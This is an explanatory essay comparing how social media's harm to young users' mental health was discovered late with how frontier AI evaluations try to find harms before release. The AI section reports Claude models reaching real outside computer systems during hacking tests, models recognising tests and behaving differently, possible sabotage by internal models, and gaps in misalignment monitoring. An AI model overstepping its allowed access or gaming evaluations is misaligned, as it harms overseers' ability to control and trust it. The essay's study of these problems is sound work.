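Facebook started at Harvard University in February 2004 as a website where students could post profiles and look at one another's. By 2021, 4.3 billion people had an account on some social media platform. Critics blame the platforms for harms ranging from bullying to political hatred, some much easier to foresee than others. The most heated dispute is over depression and anxiety among young users. This harm is hard to use as a test of the information horn because researchers still disagree about how much of it there is.

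Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions that *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) separates. The first is whether ordinary use of the platforms makes some teenagers ill. The second is whether the platforms caused the rise in teenage depression that began in many Western countries in the early 2010s. Someone can believe that Instagram harms some girls without believing that it explains the whole trend. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, answers yes to both questions in a bestselling book, and he and Rausch call their essay "the case for the prosecution".

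### Warnings before 2012

Most of the early worries about social media were about harms other than depression. Parents feared that strangers would contact their children, and critics said that young people would lose the ability to concentrate, as earlier critics had said about television.

The nearest thing to an early warning came before social media was popular. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported on 169 people in Pittsburgh whom they had given computers and internet access. Those who went online most became slightly lonelier and more depressed. But when the team followed up with many of the participants later, most of the ill effects had disappeared. Early research on Facebook was fairly encouraging. In 2007 Nicole Ellison and colleagues surveyed 286 students at Michigan State University and found that heavier users had wider networks of useful acquaintances.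 Students with low self-esteem seemed to benefit most.

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a great deal of time on social media sites. The warning was specific, naming a product, a harm and a group at risk, but it had little research behind it. Two years later, researchers found no link between time on the sites and clinical depression in 190 university students. A survey of 425 students in Utah, published in early 2012, provided a better clue. Those who had used Facebook longest were more likely to think that other people were happier than themselves.

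People who designed the platforms may have had reasons for concern. In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, said that its creators had set out to take up as much of users' time and attention as possible, and that likes and comments gave them "a little dopamine hit". He said the creators had understood that this exploited a weakness in human psychology. Haidt and Rausch treat his remarks as an admission that the company knew it was doing harm. But Parker described a plan to keep people's attention and did not say anyone had expected depression. He was also speaking more than ten years later, and hindsight could have affected his memory.

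### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's first two years. The company opened the site to one group of colleges after another before admitting the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the staggered college openings to compare students who already had access with students who did not yet have it.

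They found the dates when Facebook reached 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which used to list the colleges it had reached. The American College Health Association then matched the dates to its own student health survey, which had more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008. Suppose, for example, that the share of students reporting depression rises from 25 to 29 per cent at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 22 to 24 per cent at a college without it. Causes common to both colleges probably account for 2 points of the 4-point rise at the first, which leaves 2 points to attribute to Facebook.

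Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of students with depression from 25 per cent to about 27 per cent. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus or came from poorer families. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank. Both results suggest that students were comparing their own lives with what they saw on the site.

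More selective colleges got Facebook first, and their students already had worse mental health. This matters less than it might seem, because the study compares changes in mental health, and the colleges had been following similar trends beforehand. The estimated effect ranges from 0.077 to 0.137, depending on the adjustments. Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could account for 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019, but only if the effect stayed the same throughout. This seems a large assumption, since Facebook in 2005 had no news feed and hardly anyone used it on a phone. The study also covers only college students, so it can't show how TikTok affects a 13-year-old girl.

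### A study that could have appeared in 2008

All the survey responses and the list of dates existed by the spring of 2008, and economists had been making this kind of comparison for years. The survey did not ask about social media, but the association could have added the dates then, as it later did. The work needed a few researchers and no new data, but it did not appear until 14 years later.

An earlier paper would have been less persuasive than this suggests. Even with all the data, the effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.02 to 0.15 standard deviations. With half as much data, the margin of error would have been about 40 per cent wider, and researchers could not have ruled out zero by the usual standard. They could not have expected a clear answer from a study done during the rollout.

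They also needed a reason to do it. Kraut's first paper gave them one, but his second made the question seem less urgent, and students' mental health had not yet worsened enough for people to look for an explanation. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 per cent between 2008 and 2018. Somebody could probably have discovered the harm from about 2008, but only if they were unusually interested in the question.

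Facebook could have made the evidence much stronger with almost no extra effort. It had too few servers to admit every college at once, so its staff had to choose an order. If they had chosen the order at random, they would have created a randomised experiment on hundreds of thousands of people, and any later researcher could have used it.

A paper in 2008 would have been too late for college students, since about 85 per cent of those at colleges with access already had a profile by September 2005. But it would have come before most younger teenagers had social media on their phones, which Haidt and Rausch date to about 2012. It could not have justified a ban on teenage accounts, because it did not cover teenagers, but it would have been a strong argument for testing the platforms on some teenagers before nearly all of them joined.

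### Paying people to log off

Randomised experiments can test whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people simply use it more. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report the largest such experiment in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They ran it with Meta, which owns both platforms, before the 2020 American election. The university researchers took no pay, and Meta could not block publication. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. A randomly chosen 27 per cent could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, while the rest could earn $25 by staying off for one week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks.

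Allcott and colleagues found that staying off Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance after they adjusted for the many outcomes they were testing. Both effects are small compared with the average psychological treatment, which improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, and with the decline of 0.37 in young people's emotional state between 2008 and 2022, which was measured on a different index. In a subgroup analysis that the researchers had not planned for this outcome, the Instagram effect came mainly from women aged 18 to 24.

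The experiment may understate the harm. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with other apps more than with life offline. Their friends also stayed on Instagram. If part of the harm is that teenagers no longer meet in person, a teenager who quits alone will not bring those meetings back.

Smaller trials have generally found larger effects. Haidt and Rausch cite a pooled analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The trials averaged only about 170 people each, and researchers are less likely to publish small trials that find nothing, so these effects may be too high. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, with a range of uncertainty that included zero.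 Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175, while longer breaks helped, by 0.156. Haidt and Rausch attribute the early low mood to something like withdrawal. This is plausible, but the trials were divided by length of break only after Ferguson had published his result, so the idea needs to be tested on new trials.

The newest experiments mostly show how hard it is to get people to cut down. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four by Andrea Howard and her students at Carleton University in Canada. They tried to repeat a well-known 2018 experiment in which students who limited three apps to ten minutes each a day became less lonely. In the first three experiments, with 644 people under 30, the usual limit was 30 minutes a day. Of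 the 346 people in the limited groups who provided later data, only 10 per cent kept to their limit for at least one week. In the fourth, Howard's team raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half of the people asked to cut down did not meet it on any day.

None of the groups felt better than people who carried on as usual. Dolan (2026) reports in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* that participants in the first three experiments had used social media for nearly three hours a day and cut back by only about 12 to 29 minutes. The students in the 2018 experiment had averaged only about an hour a day beforehand. Howard's results are good evidence against telling young adults to use their phones less, but they are little help in predicting what would happen if people really did.

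The organisers of a new British trial say it is the first randomised trial of limits on social media use among healthy teenagers. Yorkshire and Humber ARC's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford* describes a plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, some of whom will use an app that caps their time on social media for six weeks. According to ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, the trial's entry in a public register, the researchers will assign pupils in groups so that classmates can cut down together. The main trial was due to start in schools in autumn 2026, twenty years after Facebook opened to the public. The delay is a clear case of undone science, and ethical worries about experimenting on children explain only part of it, since companies were constantly changing what children saw.

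### The argument over small effects

Sceptics think the evidence is too weak to support the alarm. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that where studies do find a link over time, the reason may be that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently.

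Haidt and Rausch reply that such averages hide the harm by mixing girls with boys, social media with other screens, and depression with general well-being. One much-cited analysis of 226 studies found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a broad measure of well-being, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. These explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in depression and 3 per cent in anxiety, but correlations this small can accompany a large difference between the heaviest and lightest users. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five hours or more a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than one hour.

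That comparison cannot show which came first. Haidt and Rausch cite several studies that followed the same adolescents over time, including one of 6,595 Americans, in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. Ferguson replies in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026) that time on social media predicts "basically zero" once researchers allow for neuroticism, family and school. Allowing for family troubles is sensible, but allowing for neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and low, is more doubtful because it overlaps with the symptoms that social media might be causing.

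A small average effect can also matter if it applies to enough people, as with the five IQ points that children lost to lead. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. They calculate that if two weeks of lower use raised everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the number of people scoring below 41 would fall by about a third. The increase of 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook would reduce it by only about 11 per cent. That would still mean about 300,000 fewer people below 41 among the 39 million American adolescents whom Haidt and Rausch count as users, assuming that teenagers respond as adults do.

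The two sides also disagree about how much proof a government needs before it acts. Haidt and Rausch think it should act if the platforms are more likely than not to be unsafe, because if it is wrong, the main harm is that children wait until 16 to open an account. But some children, such as those who live far from any sympathetic friend, could lose a lot by waiting. In the American survey that Haidt and Rausch use to show harm, 52 per cent of teenagers said that social media made them feel more accepted or supported in hard times.

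### What Meta knew

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of pages of the company's internal research. In one study, a third of teenage girls said that Instagram made their body image problems worse, while 22 per cent said it helped. Meta replied that the question concerned girls who already had such problems, and that for 11 of the 12 difficulties it asked about, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Asking people how an app affects them is a poor way to measure its effects, whether they report harm or benefit, but the results gave Meta a good reason to run a proper experiment.

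In 2020, without telling the public, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study called Project Mercury, in which they asked some users to stop using Facebook for a week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes an internal document in which staff reported that these people felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. School districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work and blamed the result on hostile press coverage. One employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect on how people compared themselves with others. Another, according to Haidt and Rausch, warned that hiding the results would look like what tobacco companies had done. HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reports Meta's response that it stopped the study because the methods were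 flawed.

Meta should have published the study despite its flaws, but withholding it kept little from the public. Economists had already published an experiment in which people felt somewhat better after a month without Facebook, and in another set of messages Meta's data scientists discussed a result like this as outside evidence. Unlike the makers of PFAS, Meta was nowhere near twenty years ahead of public science. Its advantage was that it could have run large experiments on teenagers at any time, with exact records of what they did, which outsiders could hardly do.

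Plaintiffs' lawyers have also published private messages in which employees sound alarmed. In a chat about Instagram, two Meta researchers exchanged messages that included "IG is a drug" and "We're basically pushers". Such lines show that some of Meta's own researchers thought the product was hurting users, but the lawyers picked them from a huge number of documents, so they cannot show what most employees believed. In November 2019, Instagram and Facebook had begun testing a design that hid the number of likes on a post. According to a review by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, they introduced it to relieve the stress that like counts caused teenagers, so by then the company had at least a specific harm in mind.

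In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of similar lawsuits. It found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. The judge refused Meta and YouTube a new trial in June, and both appealed in July.

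YouTube argues that it is not a social media platform. Both companies questioned whether the case avoided an American law that protects them from liability for what users post. The woman's lawyers concentrated on design features, such as videos that play automatically. The jury had to decide what had harmed one person, so its verdict provides little evidence about the average teenager. Ferguson thinks that such verdicts have no basis in good science.

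### Dating the warning and the lock-in

For the mental health of young users, the four dates look roughly like this.

| Date | Estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First specific warning | 2011 | The paediatricians' warning about "Facebook depression" |
| Persuasive evidence | About 2020 to 2022 for a small average effect on adults and students; still disputed for teenagers | Deactivation experiments and the college study |
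| Lock-in | 2004 to 2006 for American students; roughly 2009 to 2015 for teenagers | Nearly everyone's friends had joined |
| Effective action | None yet that clearly reduced the harm | Australia's age limit began in December 2025 |

These dates fit the information horn fairly well. The first real warning came when teenagers were already joining in large numbers, and a careful reader could have doubted it. But people were ignorant partly because nobody had looked. Researchers could have done the college study by 2008 and trials with teenagers soon afterwards.

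Social media locks people in differently from asbestos or petrol. A platform's engineers can correct its design for every user within days, but users find it much harder to leave, because each one stays for the sake of the others. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study in which American students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students would also leave, the students would, on average, have paid for it to happen. The companies also earn more when people stay longer, which gives them a reason not to make changes that would be technically easy.

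### Australia's age limit

Australia's law tries to solve this problem by removing everyone under 16 at once. Since December 2025, large platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The government can seek fines of up to A$49.5 million from companies that persistently fail, and in June 2026 it announced plans to double the maximum.

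The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta alone removed 1,536,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram in the ban's first year. But one child can have several accounts, and can open another after losing one. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the online safety regulator's first survey results. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Most under-16s who had an account before the law still had one in March.

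A University of Newcastle team found much the same among 408 adolescents surveyed before the law took effect and three months after. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Only about two-thirds had encountered any age check, and many checks asked only for their age or a photo. Between 15 and 19 per cent had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

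The government defends the law by comparing it with minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is reasonable, since a drinking age can be useful even if many teenagers break it. The ban may also work better on children who have not yet started using social media, which a survey after three months could hardly detect. With leaded petrol, by contrast, American regulators could cut the lead in every driver's fuel by giving orders to a limited number of refiners, and no driver had to cooperate. Australia's law also applies to a few companies, but it depends on their telling 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, even when the younger child may be using a parent's account.

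These results support the entrenchment horn for now, although regulators are still investigating the platforms and stricter age checks could change the picture. They do not show whether social media causes depression. If 4.4 per cent of children stopped using it and each improved by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for all children would improve by less than 0.01 standard deviations, too little for a survey of even a few thousand people to detect. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws without waiting for a clearer answer. The British government cites a study of more than 300 families, described in MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026), in which teenagers slept better and felt less stressed while off social media. The families knew what they were trying out, so some may have reported the improvement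 they expected.

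## What frontier AI evaluations can reveal before release

Facebook spread to hundreds of colleges before anyone measured what it did to students' mental health. Companies that build leading AI models run frontier AI evaluations before release. These are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, used to judge its risks. If they work, they get around the information horn by revealing possible harms while the developer can still change or hold back the model, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet.

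Testing at release can still be too late. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were using an unreleased model heavily to write software and generate training data. A model that sabotaged this work could do damage before any customer had tried it. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, wants assessments to cover this period. METR (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model on the day it goes public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning.

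### The main kinds of evaluation

Knowledge tests are the cheapest evaluations to run. Specialists write questions with agreed answers, such as how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure, and researchers compare a model's score with the scores of human experts. They can repeat the test on every new version. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models beat experts on several of these tests in biology in 2025.

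Agent tasks test whether a model can put its knowledge to use. Researchers give it a goal, a computer and some tools, let it work through many steps, and check the result. METR also times skilled people on the same tasks, then estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours. METR (2026) warns that many people misread this measure as the length of time a model can work alone.

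An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task. It comes closest to measuring what a regulator worried about misuse wants to know, but it is slow and expensive.

Researchers also test what a model tends to do. They repeatedly put it in situations where it could cheat, deceive someone or exceed its authority, and count how often it does so. These tests can easily miss rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves 0.3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of behaving well in all of 1,000 independent runs. At that rate, it would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million uses.

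Finally, developers monitor models in use and sometimes find problems that their tests missed. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but left out a set of records containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. This search found nothing else as serious.

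Three incidents in 141,000 records is about one in 47,000. If each incident took up one record, 1,000 similar runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including one. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two tendencies in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier tests had revealed both tendencies, and Anthropic had described them in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, before it knew of the break-ins.

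### From test results to thresholds

Developers use evaluation results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards. They first describe a way serious harm could happen, such as a novice making a known biological weapon. Then they decide how capable a model would have to be to make that harm much easier to cause, and choose tests that such a model should pass. If the model clearly fails, they conclude that it is below the threshold. If it passes, they can run harder tests or treat the threshold as crossed.

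Easy tests are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to be much help in making one, but a model that answers them all may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Once a model does well on the easy tests, developers need evidence that is harder and more expensive to gather to show that it is safe.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were by then too easy, and its case relied on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It thought the survey was too small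 and its questions too crude to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The developer usually decides what counts as crossing its own threshold. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's current policy commits it to making a good argument about risk but lets the company judge whether the argument is good. The policy does require a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders can criticise.

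### A trial in biology

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

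The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates to decide how many people to recruit. They also report forecasts by subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
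| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts' and superforecasters' forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect small effects. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

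Other results also suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and the AI group took about six days less. A larger share of this group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices like these five times as successful. It can't rule out a 50 per cent improvement. We can also infer little from it about what a trained biologist could do with the same models, or what a novice could do with better software built around them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be usable as an estimate of the worst case. But they gave participants a working laboratory and the materials, which someone planning an attack would have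 to obtain.

Developers had also released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, eight months after the trial began. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a statement from that October in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards.

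Anthropic has one threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

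Treating the lower threshold as reached is sensible even though the 2025 trial found no significant effect. A filter that blocks some questions inconveniences a few biologists, while a biological attack could kill a great many people, so even a small probability that the model would meaningfully help an attacker justifies the filter. The higher threshold is harder to judge because no one can determine in advance the correct answers to a test about a weapon that does not exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a revised version of this threshold, so judgements from before and after August 2026 may not be comparable.

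### How well people have forecast abilities

Developers would have more time to prepare if they could predict a model's abilities before training it. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic explained why developers could do this only in part. A language model first learns by predicting text, and its average error at this task fell smoothly as developers added computing power and data, so they could forecast it. Particular skills could appear much more suddenly. The largest version of GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, while a version about a thirteenth of the size got fewer than 10 per cent.

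Some of this suddenness comes from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time will complete the task about 3 per cent of the time. Its completion rate rises to about 11 per cent if it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, 35 per cent at 90 per cent, and 60 per cent at 95 per cent. A researcher who scored only finished tasks might be surprised, because the steady progress is visible only in the scores for each step.

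Extending the long-run trend in METR's time horizons would have correctly predicted that AI could complete longer tasks, but badly underestimated how soon. The time horizons had seemed a steadier basis for forecasts, and METR's 2025 paper on them found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though faster towards the end. At the seven-month rate, they would have grown about 2.4 times in the next nine months. According to METR, they grew about six times.

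In 2026 loss became harder to predict too. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it has trained since 2022, all measured on the same sample of its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year.

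The cause of the jump is in dispute. The pseudonymous commentator gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research all at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. But gw offered this explanation after the jump, and someone who extended OpenAI's earlier trend in January 2026 would have been wrong within months whatever the cause.

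Lower loss does not translate directly into more dangerous abilities either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Anthropic publishes its own loss curve in the same article. Two broader indices of ability did not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use the chance to produce longer outputs.

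New training methods can also change how fast models improve. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. A forecaster who relied on either company's earlier record would have missed the change.

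These forecasts were too low, but the experts and superforecasters in the biology trial guessed too high. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, and it made no measurable difference. People seem to have underestimated how quickly models would improve at computer tasks and overestimated how much the models would help beginners in a laboratory.

### Which harms a test can find

Evaluations work best when people already know how the harm would happen. For example, evaluators can break an attack on a computer network into steps and test a model on each one. Such an attack resembles the familiar mechanisms that Parson thinks societies manage fairly well.

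*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment (models pursuing goals that people did not intend) and systemic risks, which arise as a society comes to rely on AI. Testing works best for misuse. Misalignment is harder to test for because evaluators have to guess which situations would bring it out. Systemic risks include mass unemployment and people losing skills they leave to machines. Grey and Segerie observe that these can happen without any single model behaving badly. A developer could therefore test every model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

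Slow harms are also hard to detect before release. The biology trial lasted eight weeks, which is long for an evaluation, but someone might lose a professional skill over ten years. By then the model that caused the loss would be long out of use, and its maker could reply that newer models are different. Asbestos researchers faced the same problem, called the latency lacuna, because factories had changed by the time cancers appeared.

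Some harms depend on what other people do. If employers begin to expect twice as much work from everyone who has an AI assistant, a trial that gives assistants to a few volunteers will miss the effect. Developers could learn more by releasing a model first to randomly chosen towns or whole workplaces and comparing them with the rest, as Facebook could have done with colleges. But a staged release exposes some people to the harm in order to find it, and the results may take years.

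Harms that nobody has thought of are the hardest to detect, because evaluators can test only for dangers they already know about. CFCs would have passed such a test in 1970. Monitoring is broader, but even when Anthropic searched 481 million records, it was looking for a known problem, unauthorised access to the internet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, would like outside investigators to work more like scientists, proposing new ideas about what could go wrong and finding inventive ways to check them. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Investigations of this kind should reveal more dangers, though nobody can tell how many would remain unknown.

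### Why a good result can mislead

Evaluators can get a misleading result even for a danger they have thought of. When every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell a strong model from a much stronger one. Models may also have seen the answers in training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that 64 tasks (about 34 per cent) in the collection METR draws on have public solutions. It is unclear how many of these are among the 97 tasks that METR's time-horizon measure takes from that collection. In November 2026 METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

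Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while poor testing can make it look less capable. A model may do much better with different instructions, more tools or more time, and evaluators rarely know whether they have found the best combination. In the biology trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI models never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine. That may reflect how beginners behave, but it makes the trial weaker evidence of what a skilled user could achieve.

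Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Cotra also suggests that developers may have trained models to do well on tests of good behaviour without making them behave better in general.

The value of a reassuring result depends on how often the test misses real danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that 95 per cent of safe models pass the test. If only 10 per cent of dangerous models also pass, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 3 per cent. If half of them pass, the chance is still about 12 per cent, and if 95 per cent pass, it stays at 20 per cent. Evaluators see the same pass in each case, so they need separate evidence of how often the test misses danger. One way to get it is to build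 a hidden fault into a model and see whether a team that doesn't know about it can find it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering its models as of July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change SiliconANGLE attributes to the hacking incidents. In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

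Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

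This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears. METR (2025) had also accepted that the risk from earlier Claude models was low, partly because their abilities were limited. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. If the methods can't detect a higher risk, Anthropic could keep reporting a low risk for some time after the risk had risen.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect its systems, so their doubts concern whether Anthropic had proved its case. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments.

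Anthropic had already conceded some of these points. In its risk report, it lists as limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Anthropic and METR therefore disagree mostly about how much confidence is justified despite these problems. Anthropic has since announced deeper access for outside evaluators, and METR expects to do future reviews on different terms.

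A second review shows how much difference access can make. Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, though with reduced confidence. METR then studied a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

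On 10 November 2026, five days after that review appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders can't easily check who was right about July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic may well be right about that, but the removal means that the company and its reviewers know more about the risk than they have shared with the regulators and researchers who might act on it.

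## Whether AI warnings arrive in time and lead to action

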